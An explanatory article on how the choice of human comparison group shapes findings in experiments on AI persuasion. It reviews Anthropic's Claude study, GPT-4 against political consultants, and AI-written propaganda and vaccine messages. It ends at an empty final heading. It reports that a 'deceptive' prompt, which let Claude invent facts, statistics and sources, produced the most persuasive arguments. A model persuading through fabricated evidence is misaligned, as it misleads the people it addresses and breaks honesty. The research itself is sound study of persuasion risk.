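# Choosing the human comparison group in tests of AI persuasion

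## How a persuasion contest is scored, and which humans the AI can face

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write arguments and hold conversations that change what people think about politics, health or charity. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure the size of this change. Many of these experiments also give people the same task as the AI, and these people form the human comparison group, or human baseline. The AI or person trying to change a view is the persuader, and the person whose view is measured is the persuadee.

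Researchers have chosen very different people for the human comparison group. Some recruited crowdworkers, members of the public who do online tasks for small payments, usually through a platform such as Prolific. Others recruited political consultants, champion debaters or professional fundraisers. Published findings range from "about as persuasive as people" to "more persuasive than experts", partly because AI models have improved and partly because the studies compared them with different people.

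### Rating a view twice

The usual experiment has three steps, described in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A persuadee reads a claim and rates how much they agree with it, reads an argument for the claim, and then rates their agreement again. The rating scale varies between studies. Anthropic used a seven-point scale. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues averaged five questions scored from 0 to 100, because they expected changes too small for a coarse scale to detect.

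The raw change between the two ratings can be misleading because people answer carelessly or guess what the researcher hopes to see. So researchers add a control group, randomly assigning some persuadees to meet a persuader and others to get something neutral. Bai and colleagues gave some of their persuadees a text on the history of skiing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran live text chats for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

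The persuasive effect is the gap between the groups at the end:

persuasive effect = mean final agreement with persuasion − mean final agreement in the control group

Researchers measure the persuasive effect in percentage points (pp). Suppose persuadees who talked to an AI start at 50 and finish at 62, while the control group starts at 50 and finishes at 51. The persuasive effect is 11 pp, because one of the 12 points of movement would have happened anyway. Researchers also adjust for the first rating in their statistical model, which accounts for differences in where persuadees started and makes the estimate more precise.

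A study needs a control group to show whether the AI or the human persuaded anyone, and to support claims such as "twice as persuasive", which divide one effect by the other. It doesn't need one to show which of them persuaded more, because the control group's result cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other.

Some experiments drop the first rating. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked for opinions only after the message and relied on random assignment to make the groups alike. This design usually requires more persuadees for the same precision, but it avoids the problem of people sticking to their earlier answer, which Anthropic listed among the weaknesses of its own test.

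### Messages, conversations and impressions

Persuasion tests use two main formats. In a one-off test, the persuadee reads a single text. In a live conversation, they can object and the persuader can answer. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) showed with British adults that the format alone changes the score. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 percentage points (pp), and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9 pp. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 pp and conversation added 3.6 pp.

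Live chat also changes the human's job, because the persuader has to think and type while a stranger waits and can't redraft as they could with a written message. A tie between people and an AI on written messages is therefore weak evidence of who would win in conversation.

Some researchers score persuasion by asking readers how persuasive a text seems, instead of measuring their opinions. This is cheaper, but it may give a different result. Bai and colleagues warned that people can come to like a message more without changing their attitude. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people discuss a topic with GPT-5, which was instructed to argue one side. People rated the assistant as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, even though it then had little left to persuade them of.

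Researchers still disagree about how serious this problem is. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites evidence in favour of ratings, namely that anti-vaping advertisements people had rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Critics answer that a link across individuals does not show which message persuades more. The readers who find a text convincing may be the ones who shift, yet text A can still get higher ratings than text B while shifting people less. A contest between AI and humans ranks messages, so this objection applies fully, and measured change is the safer score. For the same reason, results stated as a win probability, the chance that readers rate a random AI text above a random human one, need separate handling.

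Researchers can also score a contest by people's behaviour. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) counted how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was pushing. Other experimenters have counted donations.

### The possible opponents

Each human comparison group answers its own question.

| Human comparison group | Question the result answers |
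|---|---|
| Average crowdworkers | Is the AI more persuasive than an ordinary person who agrees to try? |
| Crowdworkers paid by results | Is it more persuasive than an ordinary person with a reason to try hard? |
| Domain experts | Is it more persuasive than someone who knows the subject? |
| Professional writers and campaigners | Could an organisation use it in place of the people it now pays? |
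| Self-selected debaters | Does it hold its own among people who argue by choice? |
| The best of many | Can any person in the pool still do better? |
| Finished campaign advertisements | Does it beat what campaigns already send out? |

There is a reasonable case for comparing the AI with ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities in general, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. That sample suits a claim about "human-level" ability, but it suits a claim about political campaigns much less well because campaigns hire selectively. Ordinary people with no stake in the outcome may also hardly try, which, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, can inflate the AI's apparent lead.

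In persuasion tests, "expert" can mean someone who knows the topic, such as a doctor discussing vaccines, or someone skilled at persuasion, such as a professional fundraiser. The same person may not be both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires authors to state the experts' domain, their education or professional experience, and how they were recruited, because outsiders otherwise cannot interpret the comparison. Readers of persuasion studies need the same details.

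Some tests in other fields openly use the best of multiple human attempts as their baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, defines its expert baseline as the best human attempt at each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. At least two experts attempt each task, so "best" may mean the better of two. The best of a thousand attempts would also be called "best", but it would be a far higher bar.

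The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against several groups on the same ten political issues. The AI led randomly chosen crowdworkers by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters by 4.6. Its lead over the crowdworkers was nearly twice its lead over the debaters, but it beat every group. With an older model, the choice of opponent could have decided the winner. Bai and colleagues collected their data in 2022, with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found people and AI within about half a point of each other. They thought that experts might well have beaten the AI.

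The result can also change with the AI model, even when the type of human comparison stays the same. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 participants, and found them about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and found that the chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Any claim about how AI compares with humans therefore needs to include the model's name and the date, as well as a description of the humans.

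### Ten writers and one AI

To isolate how the choice of humans affects the result, suppose that ten people and one AI each write a message on the same issue, and that we know the true persuasive effect of each message.

| Writer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

The AI scores 9 pp. It beats the average of all ten people (5 pp) by 4 pp, matches the average of the top three, H, I and J (9 pp), and loses to J alone (12 pp) by 3 pp. The same eleven scores can therefore be accurately reported as the AI beating, matching or losing to humans, depending on the comparison group.

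Which result to emphasize depends on whom the AI would replace. A charity that would otherwise ask whichever volunteer is free gains 4 percentage points, on average, by using the AI, but a campaign that has already tested all ten writers and hired J loses 3 percentage points by switching.

The three answers differ only because the writers' scores vary so much. The standard deviation of their scores, which measures the spread between persuaders, is about 3 pp. If every writer had scored 5, the average, the top three and the best would all give the same result. Real spreads may be much smaller than in this invented example. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a spread of 0.7 pp after pooling the human groups in their 2026 chats.

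Real experimenters never see true effects either, only scores that are partly luck, and the top scorer has probably had some good luck. J's 12 would probably shrink in a second test, a pattern known as the winner's curse. The size of the pool also matters, because the best of a hundred writers will usually beat the best of ten.

### Pay, practice and discarded drafts

Two experiments can recruit the same kind of people and still give them very different chances of doing well, most visibly through pay. Bai and colleagues offered $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message, an average of $2 for each of the 50 writers on the first issue. In the 2026 chats, random crowdworkers earned £12 an hour with a possible £10 bonus, while canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

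Better-paid persuaders also tend to be better prepared. The debaters had 21 days' notice of the issues, about eight hours of paid research and some practice conversations, while the random crowdworkers had no notice. So the 3.6 pp difference between the AI's leads over the two groups cannot be attributed to skill alone. Professionals may also be working in unfamiliar conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that their political consultants may normally work in groups and spend weeks or months on their material.

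Researchers can also prepare the AI. In the 2026 political chats, they instructed it to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people. The human persuaders had no feedback on how persuasive they had been before a later round of coaching.

AI and human persuaders write at different lengths and speeds unless researchers equalize them. For the consultants' contest, the researchers told GPT-4 to aim for 187 words, the average length of the human messages. In the first study by Bai and colleagues, the AI's messages averaged 189 words and the people's 158. The gap is much larger in live chat, where Hackenburg and colleagues recorded debaters writing 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. Throughput is the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time.

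Human writers discard bad drafts before anyone sees them, and an AI can do the same on a larger scale. Bai and colleagues had people pick the most promising of five AI messages, which added 0.94 points to the effect, just short of statistical significance. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues automated the selection. At every turn, a second model scored at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of two openly available models by an average of 2.3 percentage points. A human persuader in a live chat has only one attempt at each reply, so such a contest compares a selected AI reply with an unselected human one.

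### Reading a tie

Experimenters test samples of people, so every result has a margin of error. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, researchers report "no significant difference". This means that the data do not rule out equality, but they may not rule out a wide range of differences either.

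In the smoking-ban study by Bai and colleagues, the AI's messages had an effect 0.26 points larger than the people's, with an interval from −1.60 to 2.12. The human messages had an effect of 3.36 points, so the AI could have been anywhere from about half to more than one and a half times as persuasive as people. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured "no difference" by about 25 to 1. This is evidence for a tie, but its strength depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis assumes.

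In the 2026 chats, a slowed-down AI and coached debaters differed by 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The interval is about as wide as the earlier one, but the debaters' effect was 9.7 pp, so any gap within the interval is less than a fifth of that effect. This is much stronger evidence of a tie. To claim equality properly, researchers would name in advance the smallest difference that matters, then show that every value in the interval is smaller than that in either direction.

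Pooling studies narrows the confidence interval but again raises the question of who the humans were. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and most of the studies used models older than today's. The average difference between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This average blends contests that came out differently, since about three quarters of the variation between the results was more than chance would produce. The researchers looked for causes in the AI model, the conversation format and the subject, but their list of study features omits the human persuaders' pay and preparation, and whether they persuaded people for a living.

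## Crowdworkers: Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and five colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, wrote arguments about as persuasive as those written by people. The human arguments scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI has improved since then, and one of the six, Jack Clark (2026), wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, that AI systems are "today, better than humans at text-based persuasion". The 2024 result depended on who wrote the human arguments and how their results were averaged, and other choices could have put the same model ahead of people or behind them.

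### Writers, prompts and readers

The team picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim for and one against, making 56 claims. The team randomly assigned three crowdworkers to each claim and asked each to write a message of about 250 words defending it. The crowdworkers could write in any style. They knew that other participants would judge their work and that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus.

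Five Claude models defended the same claims at the same length. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were small, cheap models, while Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were the larger models of three successive generations. Each model worked from four prompts:

- **Compelling case:** convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- **Expert role-play:** act as an expert persuasive writer and mix appeals to emotion, logic and credibility.
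- **Logical reasoning:** justify the position with convincing logic.
- **Deceptive:** make the argument as convincing as possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

Three people read each argument and rated their support for its claim before and after, from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support). An argument's score was the average change among its three readers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, puts the average change at around half a point for both human-written arguments and those written by the best Claude model.

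The design implies the following totals for the main comparison:

| | Crowdworkers | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments per claim | 3, each by a different person | 4, one from each prompt |
| Arguments on all 56 claims | 168 | 224 |
| Readers' ratings | 504 | 672 |

Adding the other four models brings the total to 3,864 ratings. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) counts 3,939 rows in the data Anthropic released, each holding a claim, an argument and one reader's two ratings. The control arguments probably account for most of the 75 extra rows. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which also uses the data, lists 3,882 "arguments", but that figure must count each argument once per reader, since each had three readers and there are only about 1,300 different arguments.

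The study had 3,832 participants, so the typical reader rated only one argument. Few people rated two arguments that could be compared, which makes it hard to tell a good argument from an easily persuaded reader. Even with so many participants, the study provides little evidence about any single argument. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* described the 3,832 participants as having been "presented with each claim", which misleadingly suggests thousands of readers per claim. It mentioned that the team had used different prompts, including a deceptive one, and had chosen less polarized topics, but it did not describe the human writers.

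For the control, people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their views barely moved, which suggests that careless answering did not produce the half-point shift. The control is weaker evidence that people weren't trying to please the researchers, because someone might politely shift their rating by a point on the ethics of space exploration but not on the freezing point of water. Such politeness would probably raise the scores of human and AI arguments alike, so it would distort the size of the effects more than the comparison between them.

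The rating scale may also have made a tie more likely. Most readers either kept their first answer or moved up by one point. If mediocre and excellent arguments both tend to move readers by zero or one point, the measured difference between them shrinks, and so does any measured difference between the people and the AI.

### An average writer against an average prompt

Anthropic compared the average persuasiveness of all the human arguments with the average across all four prompts. The human average measures how persuasive a typical crowdworker who accepts the task is. Good and bad writers count equally, and nobody screened the arguments first.

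The AI average is harder to interpret. A person using Claude to persuade would choose the prompt that worked best rather than rotate through all four, and across the models the best was the deceptive one. Logical reasoning and evidence also worked better than rhetorical or emotional language. So the average probably understates how persuasive Claude 3 Opus could be for someone willing to lie, and it may overstate how persuasive it could be for someone who wanted only honest arguments. Because the people's lead over the four-prompt average was too small to be significant, testing only the deceptive prompt or only the honest ones could have changed the conclusion.

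It isn't obvious which prompts make the fairest comparison. The crowdworkers were free to choose their approach, so their brief didn't forbid making up statistics, but it didn't explicitly allow it either, as Claude's deceptive prompt did. For a closer match, researchers would give people and AI the same written instructions and report honest and deceptive arguments separately. They would also have to choose the best prompt for Claude 3 Opus in particular, because Anthropic found that the prompts worked differently on different models.

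Anthropic did not test text that Claude drafted and a person then edited. That would have been closer to how a campaign might use the model, and Anthropic thought the edited text might be more persuasive than text written by either one alone.

### Why three readers cannot find the best argument

Reanalysing the data to compare the highest-scoring human argument on each claim with the best AI prompt would raise the human average, but much of the increase would be due to luck. The reason to consider this comparison is that a campaign with three drafts would send out the best one.

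Suppose that readers' individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three readers then has a standard error of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points, which is larger than the half-point effect being measured. Now suppose that the three writers on a claim are equally good. One of them will still come out on top, and with three roughly normal scores the expected lead of the highest over the true value is 0.85 standard errors:

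lift from luck = 0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.49 points

Because of the winner's curse, the "best" human arguments would appear to shift readers by about 1 point instead of 0.5, even though no writer was better than any other.

Luck would raise the best AI prompt's score much less. Each prompt produced 56 arguments per model, so its score is based on 168 ratings and has a standard error of about 0.08 points. Picking the highest-scoring of four equally good prompts adds only about 0.08 points on average, so the proposed contest would favor the people by roughly 0.4 points through luck alone. Choosing the best of Claude's four arguments separately for each claim would instead favor the AI, which would gain about 0.59 points from luck against the people's 0.49 because it had four attempts and they had three.

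Real writers do differ in persuasiveness, but scores from three readers per argument would often miss the difference. On the same assumptions, if one argument is truly 0.3 points more persuasive than another, the weaker one will score higher about 36% of the time with three readers each. This falls to about 12% with 30 readers each and about 2% with 100.

The existing data could be reanalyzed without bias by using two readers' ratings to choose the best argument on each claim and only the third reader's rating to score it. The luck that helped an argument get chosen would then not count towards its score. However, two readers' ratings are too few to identify the best argument reliably. If the writers' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the chosen argument would be only about 0.05 points better than average, while the truly best of three would be about 0.17 points better.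 We would therefore learn little from the reanalysis about how persuasive the best crowdworkers were.

Anthropic also could not rely on an AI judge to make the selection, because when it had models score persuasiveness, their scores did not correlate well with the human ones. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily, or lack the social understanding the task needs. Another possible explanation is that each human score averaged the ratings of only three people. Such averages are so noisy that even a very good judge's scores would correlate poorly with them.

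Overall averages are much more reliable, because the errors largely cancel across hundreds of ratings. With the same assumed standard deviation, the difference between the average of the 504 human ratings and that of the 672 ratings for Claude 3 Opus would have a margin of error of about ±0.12 points, or slightly more once differences between arguments are included. That is nearly a quarter of the half-point effect, so the test could have detected a large gap between crowdworkers and Claude but could easily have missed a modest one.

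### The trend survives, the parity may not

Anthropic acknowledged that its crowdworkers were not experts in persuasion and that experts might have outperformed both them and the AI. It said this "would not undermine our findings with respect to scaling trends", meaning the rise in persuasiveness from one Claude generation to the next.

The reply is correct about the trend. Within both the small and the large models, each new generation scored higher than the last. This trend compares Claude models with each other, so it doesn't depend on the human score and would hold even if Anthropic had recruited no human writers. But it rests on two small models and three large ones, and the generations differed in more than size.

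The reply doesn't work for the other headline finding, that Claude 3 Opus was "roughly as persuasive as humans". Suppose that Claude and the crowdworkers both moved readers by 0.5 points. Trained persuaders might have moved them by 0.75, which would make the same Claude arguments a third less persuasive than the human ones. If a less motivated group had managed only 0.35, Claude would have been much more persuasive. The AI's lead did vary with the comparison group in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 chats, where it was 2.6 percentage points smaller against tournament-selected crowdworkers than against random ones.

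The human score also affects forecasts of when AI will pass it. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested 24 language models on ten US policy issues, using three messages per model on each issue. It compared the AI messages with ten human messages, one per issue, that earlier research had found persuasive. This is a higher standard than an average over untested drafts, but it rests on very few texts. Jones and Bergen put the human messages' effect at around 8.5% and the largest models' at up to around 10%.

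In that study, persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each further gain required a much larger model. Jones and Bergen reported Kobi Hackenburg's estimate that a model with 30 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) might be only 1.25 percentage points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. At that rate, if the human score were 2.5 points higher, a model would have to be 10,000 times larger to match it. The estimate covered only single written messages and growth in size, whereas the models that beat champion debaters in 2026 did so in live conversation.

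Replacing crowdworkers with professionals does not always raise the human score. Jones and Bergen describe a 2023 study that compared GPT-3 with real COVID-19 vaccine messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On a scale from −2 to 2, unvaccinated people's attitudes averaged +0.5 after the GPT-3 messages and −0.39 after the CDC's. Jones and Bergen favored using expert or real-world messages because these make it easier to see what AI adds to the persuasion people already encounter. Comparing Claude with crowdworkers could not show this, because Anthropic commissioned the crowdworkers' arguments for the experiment.

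Bai and colleagues, who had earlier found a tie between people and GPT-3, also used crowdworkers. Their smoking-ban writers at least had to support the ban, scoring 60 or more out of 100, while Anthropic assigned claims at random, so some of its writers probably defended claims they disagreed with. Hackenburg and colleagues still objected in 2025 that messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing platforms "can be of poor quality". They had not measured how much weaker such messages were, but because of this concern they collected their own human messages from professional political consultants.

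## Professional writers: GPT-4 against political consultants

In late 2023, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a test on 4,955 Americans that compared messages by eight US political consultants with messages by OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's messages moved readers two to three percentage points further on average. Almost all of that lead came from right-leaning messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats.

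### Eighteen messages on three issues

The team chose three polarized issues (vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deporting illegal immigrants) and collected messages on both sides of each. The consultants all worked, or had worked, in political messaging strategy. The researchers asked them to try their best to persuade a reader in fewer than 200 words, and kept recruiting until they had three messages for each of the six positions. GPT-4 also wrote three per position. The researchers gave it a target of 187 words instead of a limit and told it to try to pass as human, though they call the two briefs identical.

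Each participant read one message per issue. All of a participant's messages came from the same type of author and took the same side, either for or against the stated positions. A control group read no messages. Everyone then answered four questions per issue on scales from 0 to 100. Some participants read messages that GPT-4 had written in character as a Democrat or a Republican. The study mainly tested this role-play, which gave GPT-4 no significant overall advantage over writing without a role.

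Without role-play, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.01 percentage points when arguing for a position and by 2.35 when arguing against it. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of about 0.9 to 5.2 and 0.2 to 4.5. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between the consultants and the role-playing GPT-4, but not this one.

"For" and "against" each mix left-leaning and right-leaning messages. Sorting the six results by political leaning shows a clearer pattern:

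| Position argued | Leaning | GPT-4's lead (pp) | Significant after correcting for six tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | Right | 4.1 | Yes |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.4 | No |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | Right | 6.3 | Yes |
| Elections are not rigged | Left | 0.9 | No |
| Deportations are a bad solution | Left | −0.1 | No |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.5 | No |

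GPT-4's lead averages 4.6 points on the right-leaning positions and 0.8 on the left-leaning ones. Each left-leaning result has a margin of error of two or three points, so GPT-4 and the consultants look about equal there, but either could have a small lead.

The results split the same way when the role-playing GPT-4's assumed party matched the reader's. GPT-4 led the consultants by an average of 5.8 points on the right-leaning positions and trailed them by 0.5 on the left-leaning ones. This result does not independently confirm the split, because both comparisons use the same 18 human messages. If the consultants' right-leaning texts happened to be poor, GPT-4 would have an advantage on those positions in both comparisons.

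### Arguing against one's own side

The team had trouble recruiting conservative consultants, so Democrats wrote the messages for deportations and against vaccine mandates. The researchers compared word counts to check whether the Democrats had put less effort into those messages. *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* reports that the consultants averaged 188 words for left-leaning messages and 184 for right-leaning ones. GPT-4 without role-play averaged 171 words for both.

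The word counts show that the consultants did not write just a few lines for the other side, and that GPT-4 did not win by writing more. But they are weak evidence of effort, because a 200-word limit pushes careful and careless writers towards the same length. A consultant could write 184 words using the first arguments that came to mind, or spend a day choosing better ones. Records of time spent and drafts discarded would have been better evidence of effort.

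The researchers acknowledge that even a consultant who tried equally hard might write worse arguments for a view they reject. The consultant may not know which arguments supporters find convincing, or may find the strongest ones distasteful and avoid them. If so, right-leaning consultants might have done much better on the same positions.

The results for Democratic readers fit this explanation. When GPT-4 played a Democrat arguing the right-leaning side, it beat the consultants among these readers by 13.0 points on elections, 8.4 on deportations and 7.4 on vaccine mandates. Among readers of both parties combined, its leads were 6.7, 4.9 and 5.9 points. Since the sample was almost evenly split, its leads among Republicans must have been about 0.4, 1.3 and 4.4 points. The consultants therefore fell furthest behind when persuading fellow Democrats to abandon Democratic positions, a task that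 a Democratic campaign would not give them. Some of the difference may also arise because many Republicans already agreed with the right-leaning messages, which would leave both GPT-4 and the consultants less room to persuade them.

Later evidence, at least for newer models, counts against another possible explanation, which is that AI is better at making right-leaning arguments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, all four models tested in November 2025 were more persuasive when arguing for the more Democratic position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 26 percentage points when arguing for that position and by 12 when arguing for the other. The experiment covered only immigration and the minimum wage, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so different people heard the two sides. This is weak evidence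 about GPT-4, but it makes the consultants' politics a more plausible cause of the asymmetry.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need consultants from both parties, each writing messages for both sides. If Republican consultants matched GPT-4 on right-leaning messages but fell behind on left-leaning ones, conviction would probably explain the gap. If they fell behind on right-leaning messages too, there would be stronger evidence that GPT-4 beats professionals.

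The left-leaning results matter most to a Democratic campaign deciding whether to replace its writers, and they are close to a tie. A Republican campaign learns less from the comparison because it would not normally hire these consultants. An influence operation that wants to argue several sides at once has more reason to care about the overall result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency, whose bots posed as liberal Americans in 2016, as an example of such an operation. GPT-4 could write for either party on request, while a human operation might need different writers for each.

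### What "expert" meant

The consultants counted as experts because of their jobs. The researchers report their average age (36), gender and party, but not their years of experience, pay or past results. The experiment also did not include crowdworkers, so it cannot show whether the consultants wrote more persuasively than ordinary people would. Being paid to write political messages is good evidence of experience but weaker evidence of skill at this task.

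Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a message of 8 to 12 sentences may be unfamiliar to people who normally write slogans, full speeches or debate rebuttals. The consultants worked without colleagues, weeks of drafting or test results, whereas campaigns can try several versions on voters before choosing one. The experiment measured what a consultant can produce on request, which may be much less persuasive than what a consulting firm can produce for a client.

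Most of the consultants would take part only if they stayed anonymous. Anonymity may have let them argue for deportations without embarrassment, but it also meant that a weak message could not damage their reputations. The study cannot show which effect was stronger.

The researchers gave GPT-4 only simple prompts, and its messages weren't tested or revised either. They expected that a determined user could get more persuasive messages from it by generating, testing and rewriting. The study therefore compared first attempts from both sides, and it doesn't show which side would improve more with further work.

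### Three messages per position

With three human messages per position, one weak message can change the result. If two messages move readers by 6 points each and the third by nothing, the average is 4. Readers of the study can't tell from the average alone whether the consultants were generally less persuasive or one or two of them wrote unusually weak messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe random effects for readers, which let the statistical model treat the participants as a sample from a larger population, but none for messages. The margins of error therefore show how the results might change with new readers of the same 18 texts, but not with new texts by other consultants.

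A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the true effects of messages on the same position have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each headline comparison sets nine human messages against nine from GPT-4, so the choice of messages adds its own standard error:

standard error from messages = 2 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.94 points

Combining this with the standard error of about 1.1 points from sampling readers gives a total standard error of √(1.1² + 0.94²), or about 1.45 points. The interval for GPT-4's 3.01-point lead would widen to between 0.2 and 5.8, and the interval for its 2.35-point lead would run from −0.5 to 5.2, which includes zero. If the standard deviation were only 0.7 points, as it was between persuaders in the 2026 chats, both leads would stay significant. However, eight people wrote the 18 messages, so some messages share an author and provide less independent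 evidence than the calculation assumes.

Hackenburg and colleagues have published the messages and raw data, so other researchers could look for weak messages and fit a model that allows for differences between messages, but the sample would still include only eight consultants.

### Using text that professionals have already published

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using text that an organization has already released. The professionals wrote it in their usual format, for their usual employer, with the time and review they normally get. Researchers also learn whether AI improves on something that people already read. But they no longer control the brief, so the two texts may differ in length, purpose and audience as well as in who wrote them.

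*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared COVID-19 vaccine messages from GPT-3 with ten from the CDC, the US public-health agency. The researchers generated 92 messages with GPT-3, of which 22 were accurate, relevant and persuasive in intent without editing, and chose ten to represent the AI's best work. They did not select among the CDC's messages for quality because they assumed official text was consistently professional. Some of the GPT-3 prompts included official vaccine messages as examples to imitate.

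The 852 participants each read one message, and those who read GPT-3's rated the arguments as stronger and had more positive attitudes to vaccination afterwards. Jones and Bergen reported a gap among unvaccinated people, +0.5 for GPT-3's messages and −0.39 for the CDC's, that is less dramatic than their review suggests. They describe a scale from −2 to 2, but it had nine points and vaccinated readers averaged about 3.5, so it must have run from −4 to 4. The study also had no control group, so the negative figure does not mean that the CDC's messages put people off.

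Some of the CDC's texts were written to inform as well as persuade. One explained that people count as fully vaccinated two weeks after their last dose, then encouraged them to get vaccinated. A health agency has good reason to include that fact, but it takes up space in a short message that was scored only on persuasion. The CDC's texts were also longer, averaging 65 words to GPT-3's 49.

In a second experiment, Karinshak and colleagues varied the source named beside the messages. With no source shown, attitudes averaged 2.80 after GPT-3's messages and 2.29 after the CDC's. When both were labeled as the CDC's, the averages were 2.49 for GPT-3 and 2.76 for the CDC. This reversal may be chance, but it illustrates a problem with using published text. Hiding the source makes the writing easier to compare, but real CDC messages carry the CDC's name, which may be part of why they work.

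Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, matched their texts more closely. They took six articles from covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. To set the topic, they gave it a sentence or two containing the original's main point, and to set the style, three propaganda articles on other subjects. They also discarded outputs that were much shorter or longer than the real articles. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults took part, and the results depended on how much a person helped GPT-3:

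| What participants read | Share agreeing with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists' when all 18 were counted, and equally persuasive once a person removed two of them or improved the prompt. The 52.7% figure is less trustworthy because the researchers chose the best article on each topic using the same survey answers they used to score it, so the winner's curse inflates the result. The propagandists had only one article per topic, so their score was not inflated in this way.

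The choice of main claims may also have favoured GPT-3. The researchers had to identify each original's main point, which was hard when an article made several. They gave GPT-3 the passage they had chosen, while the original writer might have been arguing mainly for something else. Goldstein and colleagues recognized this problem and also compared credibility and writing style, where GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals. But the originals set a low standard, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

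DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation, switched to AI in September 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) randomly picked ten of its articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after, and tested them on 880 Americans. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. After the switch, the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its previous level. Random selection makes these articles more representative than a hand-picked set. However, the "human" articles were mostly copied from other outlets, and the site changed which outlets it drew on when it adopted AI. The comparison therefore shows how the operation's output changed, but it is much weaker evidence on whether GPT-3 writes better propaganda than a person.

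### Advertisements and health pages in 2025 and 2026

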